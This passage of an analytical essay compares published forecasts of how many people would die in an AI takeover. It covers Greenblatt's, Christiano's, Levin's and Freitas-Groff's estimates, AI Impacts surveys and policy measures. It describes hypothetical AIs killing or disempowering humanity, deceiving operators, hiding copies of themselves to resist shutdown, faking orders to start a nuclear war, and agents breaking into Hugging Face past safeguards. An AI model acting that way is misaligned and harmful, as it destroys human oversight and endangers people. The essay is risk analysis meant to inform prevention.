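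The causes of death are probably not independent, although assuming they are is convenient. An AI that cared a lot about people would spare more of them both during the takeover and afterwards, so deaths from the different causes would tend to occur in the same futures. Because each person can die only once, more overlap means a lower total. Depending on the overlap, the same inputs give an expected toll of about 36 to 57 per cent. The total is therefore fairly robust to how the causes combine, but much more sensitive to some of the inputs.

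### Changing one input at a time

The table below changes one input and keeps the others fixed. It's a reconstruction, not Greenblatt's own calculation, and it assumes that an AI with no motive to spare people lets them all die.

| Change | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| Some motive to spare people is certain | 9% | 42% |
| Some motive is 50% likely | 54% | 71% |
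| Some motive is 15% likely | 86% | 91% |
| Some motive is 10% likely | 91% | 94% |
| The motive fails half the time | 22% | 64% |
| The takeover is twice as deadly | 27% | 67% |
| Active motives are twice as deadly | 26% | 54% |

The 10 and 15 per cent rows come from a reader of the Redwood Research post, who accepted the general argument but thought the chance that an AI would care even a little about people was no higher than 15 per cent. This one change raises Greenblatt's expected death toll from about half of humanity to nearly everyone. No other single change in the table has nearly as large an effect, so the main dispute is whether the AI would have any motive to spare people.

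The reader's own estimate is lower still, at 7 to 12 per cent. That includes about 1 per cent for preferences left by training, 1 per cent for bargains with distant humans who kept control of their AIs, and 5 to 10 per cent for dealings with aliens. The reader argued that making an AI care about people in a lasting way would require alignment to go very well, and that if it had gone that well there would have been no takeover. This is a fair caution about estimates that assume a takeover, since a takeover would itself be evidence that training had gone wrong. Greenblatt thinks a little care could appear even without much effort at alignment, so he treats a takeover as weaker evidence against such care.

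In the Redwood Research comment thread, Greenblatt split his estimate in a similar way. He gave a 35 per cent chance that an AI would care enough about people to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on them. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AI was interested in such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 84 per cent, almost the same as his original 85. But he accepts that they are correlated, and the two conditions on trade make 84 per cent too high.

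Without trade, only the 35 per cent remains, and the reconstruction then gives a 68 per cent chance of extinction and an expected toll of 80 per cent. Most of Greenblatt's optimism therefore depends on strangers trading for human survival, a much less comfortable basis than AIs being slightly kind. Another commenter thought the chance of trade saving people in any ordinary sense was at most 50 per cent, and would have said below 1 per cent if they had been sure they understood the problem.

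The 20 per cent chance of a weak motive failing is also disputed. One commenter compared an AI's concern for people to liking apples a hundredth as much as peaches. Somebody with those tastes would spend all their money on peaches, not 1 per cent of it on apples. Greenblatt answered that he means an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources, not one with a mild preference that it never acts on. That makes his 20 per cent easier to defend but the 85 per cent harder, because fewer AIs would meet the stricter test. In the table, a motive that fails half the time leaves the chance of extinction unchanged only because some people are assumed to survive each failure. If every failure killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 61 per cent.

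### How deadly would the takeover be?

The table also shows that about 42 per cent of people would die even if every AI had some motive to keep them alive. An AI that cares only slightly about people would still kill them if that helped it win, so the number of deaths in futures where somebody survives depends largely on how violent the takeover is.

Greenblatt's figure of 25 per cent draws partly on human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Several commenters in the Redwood Research thread objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and countries to trade with, while an AI with its own robots might need neither. This seriously weakens the comparison. Greenblatt's better argument is that an AI could gather power gradually, and that mass killing along the way would make the result less predictable and provoke a stronger response. He also asks how much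 an AI would gain by killing 90 per cent of people rather than 30. If the gain is very small, an AI acting only in self-defence might stop well short of extermination.

Another commenter worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by hacking or by faking orders, then rebuild with the surviving robots. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of people, with under a billion dying in the initial attacks. The commenter conceded that his information was probably out of date. But an AI hurrying to beat a rival might choose war even if most people would survive it.

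### Comparing forecasts with different conditions

During the discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from about 25 per cent to 35, and of the chance that it would cause something close to extinction from 15 per cent to 25. If his other estimates stayed the same, the overall chance of extinction would be about 32 per cent and the expected death toll would rise to about 57 per cent of humanity. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

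Before writing the notes, he had given a higher estimate, a 25 to 50 per cent chance that "we all die" would be a good description of the outcome. He was assuming that a superintelligence with almost totally alien goals had taken over completely, and he allowed for a tiny fraction of people surviving. Because the condition was narrower than in his notes and the outcome was defined more loosely, the higher range doesn't necessarily mean that he changed his mind.

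In 2023, Christiano put the chance that most people would die because of an AI takeover at 11 per cent. This figure includes the chance that no takeover happens. He thought a takeover 22 per cent likely, so his figures imply a 50 per cent chance that most people die if there is one. He defined "most" as more than half, and said that the chance of this was fairly close to the share of people he expected to die, so his view is nearly the same as Greenblatt's.

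Christiano's 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover consists of 15 per cent for a takeover by AIs that people build and 7 per cent for a later takeover by AIs that those AIs build. He also gave a 9 per cent chance that most people would die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI. Takeovers therefore account for only a little over half of his total 20 per cent chance that most people die.

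### Would people fight back?

John Clark Levin, who published his forecast in 2026, thinks half of humanity dying is one of the least likely outcomes. He gives a 29 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent.

Levin's main argument is that people would fight desperately if machines began boiling the oceans. They would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. In terms of the three classes, people who began as irrelevant would become threatening. Levin thinks there are few stable situations in which an AI kills billions of people but lets the rest live because they are so little trouble.

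He adds that societies tend to hold out and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He also compares AI takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill an intermediate share.

Levin is right that an average can describe an outcome nobody expects. Greenblatt's average of 35 per cent of people killed in futures without extinction could mean that 98 per cent die in a third of those futures and 4 per cent die in the rest. The two forecasters could then agree about the average and disagree only about whether a few survivors count as extinction.

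But the argument from resistance only works if people notice the danger while they can still do something about it. In *AI 2027*, they notice too late. An AI could also respond to an uprising by disarming people instead of exterminating them. And some disasters do have intermediate death tolls, such as the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. These objections are reasons to think intermediate outcomes are more likely than Levin's 8 per cent, but they don't show that such outcomes are likely.

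Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its losses as carefully as Greenblatt's argument requires. Current models often defy people while hallucinating or playing a malicious character, and he thinks a superintelligence might turn on humanity in a similar state, even at great risk to itself. Greenblatt allows for irrational AIs, but mainly ones that neglect a tiny priority. If an AI behaved as Levin fears, it would hardly matter how little it would have to give up to spare people.

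Levin says his forecast implies that about 89 per cent of people would die in a takeover. He seems to get this by counting only the first two groups as takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second, which gives (29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89 per cent. This leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If they made up 10 of his remaining 63 points, the expected toll would be 33 ÷ 47, or 70 per cent. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt could therefore come from how they classify these takeovers.

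### Starting from past events

The forecasts so far all begin with arguments about what an AI would do. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff instead began with how often loosely similar events had ended in disaster. Forecasters call such a group of events a reference class. They use its record to make a first estimate, then adjust for how the case at hand differs.

He gave the most weight to comparisons with the arrival of a much more capable species and with other proposed threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered disease. He gave less weight to comparisons with governments and corporations, earlier inventions, existing AI systems and defective products. For each, he estimated how often extinction or serious failure occurred, or what share of resources the newcomer took. He made these estimates for the first ten years after superhuman AI arrives, the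 first fifty years, and all time.

The risk estimated from the species comparison depends heavily on the choice of reference class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived, which suggests a 50 per cent risk. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight lowers the estimate to 6.25 per cent, and averaging over about 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.11 per cent. Anyone who thinks only the human case is relevant will use the 50 per cent figure and see the averages as a way of avoiding the question.

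Earlier inventions present a different difficulty because none has wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical method that starts with an assumption about the risk and updates it with each invention people survive. With his starting assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the estimated risk after people survive *n* inventions is 0.5/(*n* + 1), or 2.4 per cent after twenty. If he had started by treating every level of risk as equally likely, the formula would be 1/(*n* + 2), or 4.5 per cent after twenty. The two estimates differ only because of the starting assumption.

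Freitas-Groff's combined estimates of the chance of extinction over fifty years range from 0.03 to 4 per cent. The two ends differ more than a hundredfold because they average the same list in different ways. The higher figure is an ordinary mean, which gives great weight to the largest values, while the lower is a geometric mean, calculated from odds, which gives more influence to tiny ones. For example, the ordinary mean of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent is about 5 per cent, but their geometric mean is about 0.1 per cent.

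His figures for AI control of humanity's resources are much higher, averaging 16 to 26 per cent. In his comparisons, powerful newcomers often take resources without exterminating those who had them. People use about half of the world's land, but most other mammal species still exist. Governments and corporations control much wealth and need living citizens, workers and customers. Unlike extinction, control can also be partial.

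This supports treating disempowerment and extinction as separate risks, but it provides little evidence about what would follow a takeover. A share of control isn't the same as a chance of takeover, just as a government that spends 20 per cent of a country's income doesn't have a 20 per cent chance of seizing everything. Freitas-Groff also acknowledges that some AI control could even be good for people, so it would be a mistake to divide his extinction figure by his control figure and compare the result with Greenblatt's 25 per cent.

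| Forecast | What it assumes has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | An AI takeover | About 25% extinction; about 50% of people die on average |
| Christiano, 2023 | Nothing | 22% takeover; 11% that a takeover kills most people |
| Christiano, recalculated | An AI takeover | 50% that most people die |
| Levin, 2026 | A superintelligence | 29% extinction or a tiny remnant |
| Levin, given a takeover | An outcome he counts as a takeover | About 89% of people die on average |
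| Freitas-Groff, 2023 | Superhuman AI, for its first fifty years | 0.03–4% extinction; 16–26% control of resources |

### Why none of these numbers is a measurement

Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so there is no death rate to measure and no record against which to check forecasts. Greenblatt's estimate depends most on an AI having a motive to spare people, but he admits that he ran out of time to discuss in detail why it would have one. In the Redwood Research comments, he put the chance of an AI being slightly kind at roughly 50 per cent in one reply and 35 per cent in another, though he defined kindness differently in the two replies.

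Christiano said that his numbers had half a significant figure and that he might answer 33 per cent one day, 50 the next and 66 the day after. If both the 11 and the 22 in his estimate can move that much, dividing one by the other doesn't produce a reliable 50 per cent. His agreement with Greenblatt isn't independent confirmation, because Greenblatt draws on Christiano's arguments. Freitas-Groff used more data than either, but he had to decide which events resembled superhuman AI and how much weight to give each.

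One commenter on Greenblatt's notes wondered whether people know enough to estimate these probabilities. The numbers at least help show where two people disagree, as they did for the reader who replaced 85 per cent with 10 or 15. Evidence could improve some of the estimates. Tests of whether AIs will sacrifice a goal to protect people could help show whether an AI would care slightly about them, and progress in robotics affects how soon an AI could withstand the consequences of a violent takeover. No experiment now available could show whether aliens would offer an AI something in return for human survival, and Greenblatt attributes about 60 per cent of his confidence in a motive to spare people to trade of that general kind.

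## Using the classification in risk analysis and policy

Many published figures for the risk of AI "doom" combine outcomes in which everyone dies with outcomes in which people survive but lose power to AI. A policymaker who reads that the risk is 10 per cent therefore can't tell how likely everyone is to die. Classifying an AI's attitude is meant to help predict which of the two outcomes would happen, so these figures can't be used to test a classification. They also don't help anyone choose between preventing a takeover and helping people survive one.

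### What the best-known figures add together

The most quoted figures come from the research group AI Impacts. It has run four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. The group asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

In September 2026 AI Impacts published its latest results, from a survey that researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent gave the outcome at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave it at least a 25 per cent chance. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and AI Impacts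 thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies.

In the 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the median answer was 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean was 16.2 per cent. In the latest survey, the median doubled to 10 per cent while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few respondents change their minds. Since barely half of the latest respondents answered 10 or more, the doubling is weak evidence of a large change in opinion.

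The wording of the question also changes the answers. In 2023, a separate group of respondents gave a median of 10 per cent when AI Impacts asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI. That inability is only one way for AI to cause the same outcome, so the outcome can't be likelier to happen that way than in all ways combined. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that, in the same survey, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, while 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. Both of these questions cover other outcomes as well as extinction.

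Survey estimates also depend on who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of experts may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. An event about AI risk can instead over-represent people who are worried about it. At one such event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken.

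*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10 per cent is therefore another merged figure. It is also poor independent evidence, because language models learned about AI risk largely from human writing.

A merged figure can hide a large disagreement about survival. Suppose two people both tell AI Impacts that the combined outcome has a 10 per cent chance, and both expect all of it to come from takeovers. If one accepts Greenblatt's estimates, on which about a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, that person's chance of extinction is 2.5 per cent. If the other agrees with the reader who doubted that an AI would have any motive to spare people, about nine in ten takeovers end in extinction, and the chance is 9 per cent.

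### Personal estimates and narrower questions

People often call their estimate of the danger p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that questions about it were rising in September 2026 after a warning from Anthropic. The term has no fixed meaning, and news reports can add to the confusion. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline turns this into a warning of extinction, but Christiano's 2023 figures implied that only about half of AI takeovers would kill most people.

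Estimates that clearly refer to extinction can still differ in their deadlines and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two examples. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk at about 50 per cent, with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts it at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary of the article uses "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten.

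The Forecasting Research Institute asked narrower questions in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. It defined extinction as any fall in the population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3 per cent chance and an AI-caused catastrophe 12 per cent. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 0.38 and 2.13 per cent. Both groups therefore thought a catastrophe with survivors was much more likely than extinction. Neither question covers disempowerment, and the extinction question would count humanity as extinct even if an AI kept the last 4,000 people alive in captivity.

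In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least 10 per cent of people. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, introduces this work by saying AI will probably not kill everyone but the odds are still worrying. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also includes a question about political power, to which experts gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of today's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. In that outcome some people would disempower others, and it's unclear whether a respondent to the AI Impacts question should count it.

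### Tracing the path to each endpoint

In their October 2026 article, Sienicki and Sienicki trace the steps that would have to lead to each endpoint and look for barriers that might stop the process. They don't estimate the probability of extinction. In a disaster, an AI does or enables something harmful, the harm spreads, and attempts to stop it fail. This causes a catastrophe for civilisation, and people then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Disempowerment can take another path, in which people hand over important decisions, gradually lose influence over them, and finally lose any realistic way to take them back.

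Each step in the path needs its own evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI systems could get past some safeguards, but their break-in provides almost no evidence about whether an AI could stop survivors of a catastrophe from rebuilding.

Sienicki and Sienicki also set out how the probabilities should fit together. Let *p* be the chance of an AI-related catastrophe and *Q* the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints if one happens. The risk that runs through catastrophe is

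***p* × (1 − *Q*),**

to which one has to add the chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe. If *p* were 10 per cent, *Q* were 80 per cent and the chance of purely gradual disempowerment were 3 per cent, the total would be 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how an analysis that considered only disasters could miss more than half of the risk.

In such an analysis, an AI's attitude to people would matter at particular barriers. An AI that sees its operators as a threat has a reason to disable them, while one that needs them may prefer to pay or deceive them. An AI that needs workers would also maintain their food and water supplies. If it feared a rival, it might let survivors farm but stop them from building chip factories, leaving them alive but permanently disempowered.

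Because the class can change, each phase needs its own estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 2 per cent while the AI still needs workers, 10 per cent while it seizes power, and 20 per cent during industrial expansion, each assuming that people survived the earlier phases. Humanity's chance of surviving all three is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 71 per cent. Removing the first risk altogether would raise it only to 72 per cent, but halving the last would raise it to 79 per cent.

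These figures can be multiplied because each applies only if people have survived the earlier phases. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against simply multiplying the chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, because these outcomes may not be independent.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report also analyses the danger without dividing it by the AI's attitude to people. It defines loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This includes cases where control could still be regained, though at extreme cost. The report focuses on whether AIs could undermine control, whether they would tend to do so, and whether their deployment would give them the opportunity. This division is sensible for preventing loss of control, but it leaves open what an AI would do with people afterwards.

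### How often people argue that AI would eliminate humanity

Public arguments about AI risk contain more detail than the surveys about what would happen to people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a total of 491 episodes up to March 2026. They used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects on people, then to break the summaries into chains of reasoning that link each conclusion to its premises. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and produced the final version.

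This yielded 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. The models classified 106 of these as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. They then grouped chains that used the same causal mechanism. The argument that a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity appeared in 14 chains from 12 speakers, or roughly one chain for every eight pessimistic conclusions.

| Argument | Chains | Speakers |
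|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 |
| Technology runs ahead of human control | 11 | 10 |
| AI makes people obsolete and succeeds them | 7 | 6 |
| Hostile AIs rise up and destroy humanity | 4 | 4 |
| An AI's indifference or curiosity protects people | 3 | 3 |
| AI can't cause extinction because it still depends on people | 1 | 1 |

Simple hostility is much rarer than misalignment in these interviews, so the common complaint that people who worry about AI imagine an evil robot is mostly unfair to these guests. But the first row doesn't show which class the speakers had in mind, because its causal steps include both self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, and it ends in "extinction or catastrophic harm". Much like the survey question, it combines cases where people are threats with cases where they are obstacles, and death with other outcomes.

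The counts are also not a poll of experts, because one host chose the guests. An argument that 12 people make isn't three times as likely to be true as one that four make. In the final test of the method, two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. But they compared the chains with AI-written summaries, so the test would not have caught mistakes in the summaries.

Koçak and colleagues also compared optimistic chains with pessimistic ones to find the premises on which they ultimately disagreed. About 40 per cent of these disagreements concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts and only 11 per cent values. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

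More evidence could settle part of the dispute about existential risk. It would help less in deciding how to compare a painless extinction with a miserable captivity, because that is mainly a question of values.

### Measures for each attitude

The classes suggest different ways to make a takeover less likely or less deadly. Some of these have been proposed in detail, while others are little more than rough ideas.

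| What people are to the AI | Measure | State of the proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Bargain with AIs while both sides have something to offer | Detailed legal and game-theoretic work | An AI may save its earnings for a takeover |
| Threatening | Reduce each side's fear of a first strike | Some detailed work, but devices to deter an attack are only sketches | Promises are hard to enforce after a takeover |
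| Irrelevant | Build refuges against incidental deaths | A suggestion, at least against a superhuman AI | A refuge can't survive unlimited industrial expansion |
| Any of these | Train AIs to care about people | Experiments on current models, but no proven method | The care may be crude, or may not last |

Bargaining has to begin before people lose control, because afterwards they may be unable to enforce an agreement. The Redwood Research proposal to satisfy AI preferences that require few resources and Salib and Goldstein's scheme of AI rights both depend on starting before then. They could give people more time, but that time is much less useful unless people use it to improve their control over AIs.

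People could also try to stay useful to the AI for longer, for instance by keeping power stations under manual control. But they could then cut the AI's power, which would put them in danger once robots were ready to take over the work.

Reducing an AI's fear of people requires restraint that the AI could verify. For example, a government might promise not to destroy an AI that surrendered, and store a copy of it where neither side could easily delete it. Nobody has shown how a superhuman AI could be sure that the promise would be kept, or how people could be sure that the AI hadn't hidden another copy. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights and contracts is more developed, but their idea of a system that cripples chip production after an attack is still a sketch.

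Refuges would work best if an AI stopped expanding early enough that a well-supplied shelter in a cold region could still keep people alive. If industry gave off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, a refuge would need machinery that could run for centuries without outside help. An AI dismantling the planet would destroy even that refuge.

A refuge also protects very few people, so it might prevent extinction even if nearly everyone died. If the AI considered people a threat, it might see a secret, well-equipped colony as a place to build a rival. Openly stocking the refuge with food and farming tools, and no advanced chips, would make it less alarming. Sienicki and Sienicki treat preparation for recovery as a separate safeguard that can begin long before anything fails. Such preparation would also be worth doing for pandemics and nuclear war.

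Care for people would help in all three cases. An AI that wanted people to live could spare them even after they stopped being useful, and would accept some risk or delay to do so. But slight care might not restrain an AI still fighting for power, and developers don't know how to make any degree of care last.

Measures that keep people in control don't depend on which class an AI would fall into. Sienicki and Sienicki list tests of dangerous capabilities, limits on what AIs may do without approval, restricted access to important systems, monitoring and international coordination. If these worked, nobody would have to find out whether an AI considered people useful. That makes them the safer choice when analysts disagree about the class, provided the measures have a reasonable chance of success.

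### Does the class matter for decisions?

Greenblatt, who made the most detailed estimate of deaths, says that moderate differences in such estimates should have little effect on what people do. A simple calculation supports him. Christiano's 2023 figures imply that a takeover has a 22 per cent chance of happening and would kill half of humanity on average. On those figures, with eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would save an expected 40 million lives, while reducing the share of people who die in a takeover by one percentage point would save about 18 million.

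If a takeover would instead kill 94 per cent of people, the first figure would rise to 75 million and the second would stay the same. A much gloomier view of the AI's attitude therefore strengthens the already stronger case for preventing takeovers. Making takeovers less deadly would be the better option only if a takeover killed less than 22 per cent of people, or if it were much harder to make a takeover less likely than to make it less deadly.

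The difference matters even less to people who care mainly about who controls the long-term future, because humanity loses nearly all of that future even in a takeover that spares everyone. They might consider a 25 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance about equally good reasons to prevent a takeover.

Critics in the 2023 discussion of Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that treating death as certain misleads people who care mainly about survival. A parent who wants to know whether her children will live would hardly see captivity and death as nearly the same. If she supports a risky policy because someone told her that a takeover means certain death, and the real chance of death is 50 per cent, she has based her decision on false information.

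The critics are right about this even if Greenblatt is right about priorities. "We would permanently lose control, and about half of us might die" is alarming enough to justify great effort to prevent that outcome. It is also easier to defend than "everyone will die", which a sceptic can attack by describing one plausible way for people to survive.

The class matters more when choosing between measures. Funding refuges would do little against an AI that wanted people as workers, and people would gain little by bargaining over their labour if the AI had no use for it. The class also affects when to use a measure. If people will stop being useful to the AI long before they stop being dangerous to it, a government has reason to restrict robot factories during that gap, even at some economic cost.

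Researchers who work on s-risks have a further objection, because some kinds of survival could be worse than extinction. Suppose a measure allows more people to survive a takeover, but a share *q* of the additional survivors live in misery. If each miserable life is as bad as *k* good lives are good, the measure does more good than harm only when

**1 − *q* > *k* × *q*.**

The value of *k* has to be below nine if one additional survivor in ten is miserable, and below 99 if one in a hundred is. The formula compares equal numbers of lives of equal length, but if an AI made trillions of copies of miserable digital people, their suffering could outweigh the benefit to everyone else.

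This objection is a reason to prefer measures that would also improve survivors' lives. Training an AI to respect what people want would, if it worked, improve their lives and leave them free to refuse the AI's help.

Agreement about the danger doesn't settle policy either. Portfolio reports that 72 per cent of researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey wanted more work on AI safety. But when AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower pace.
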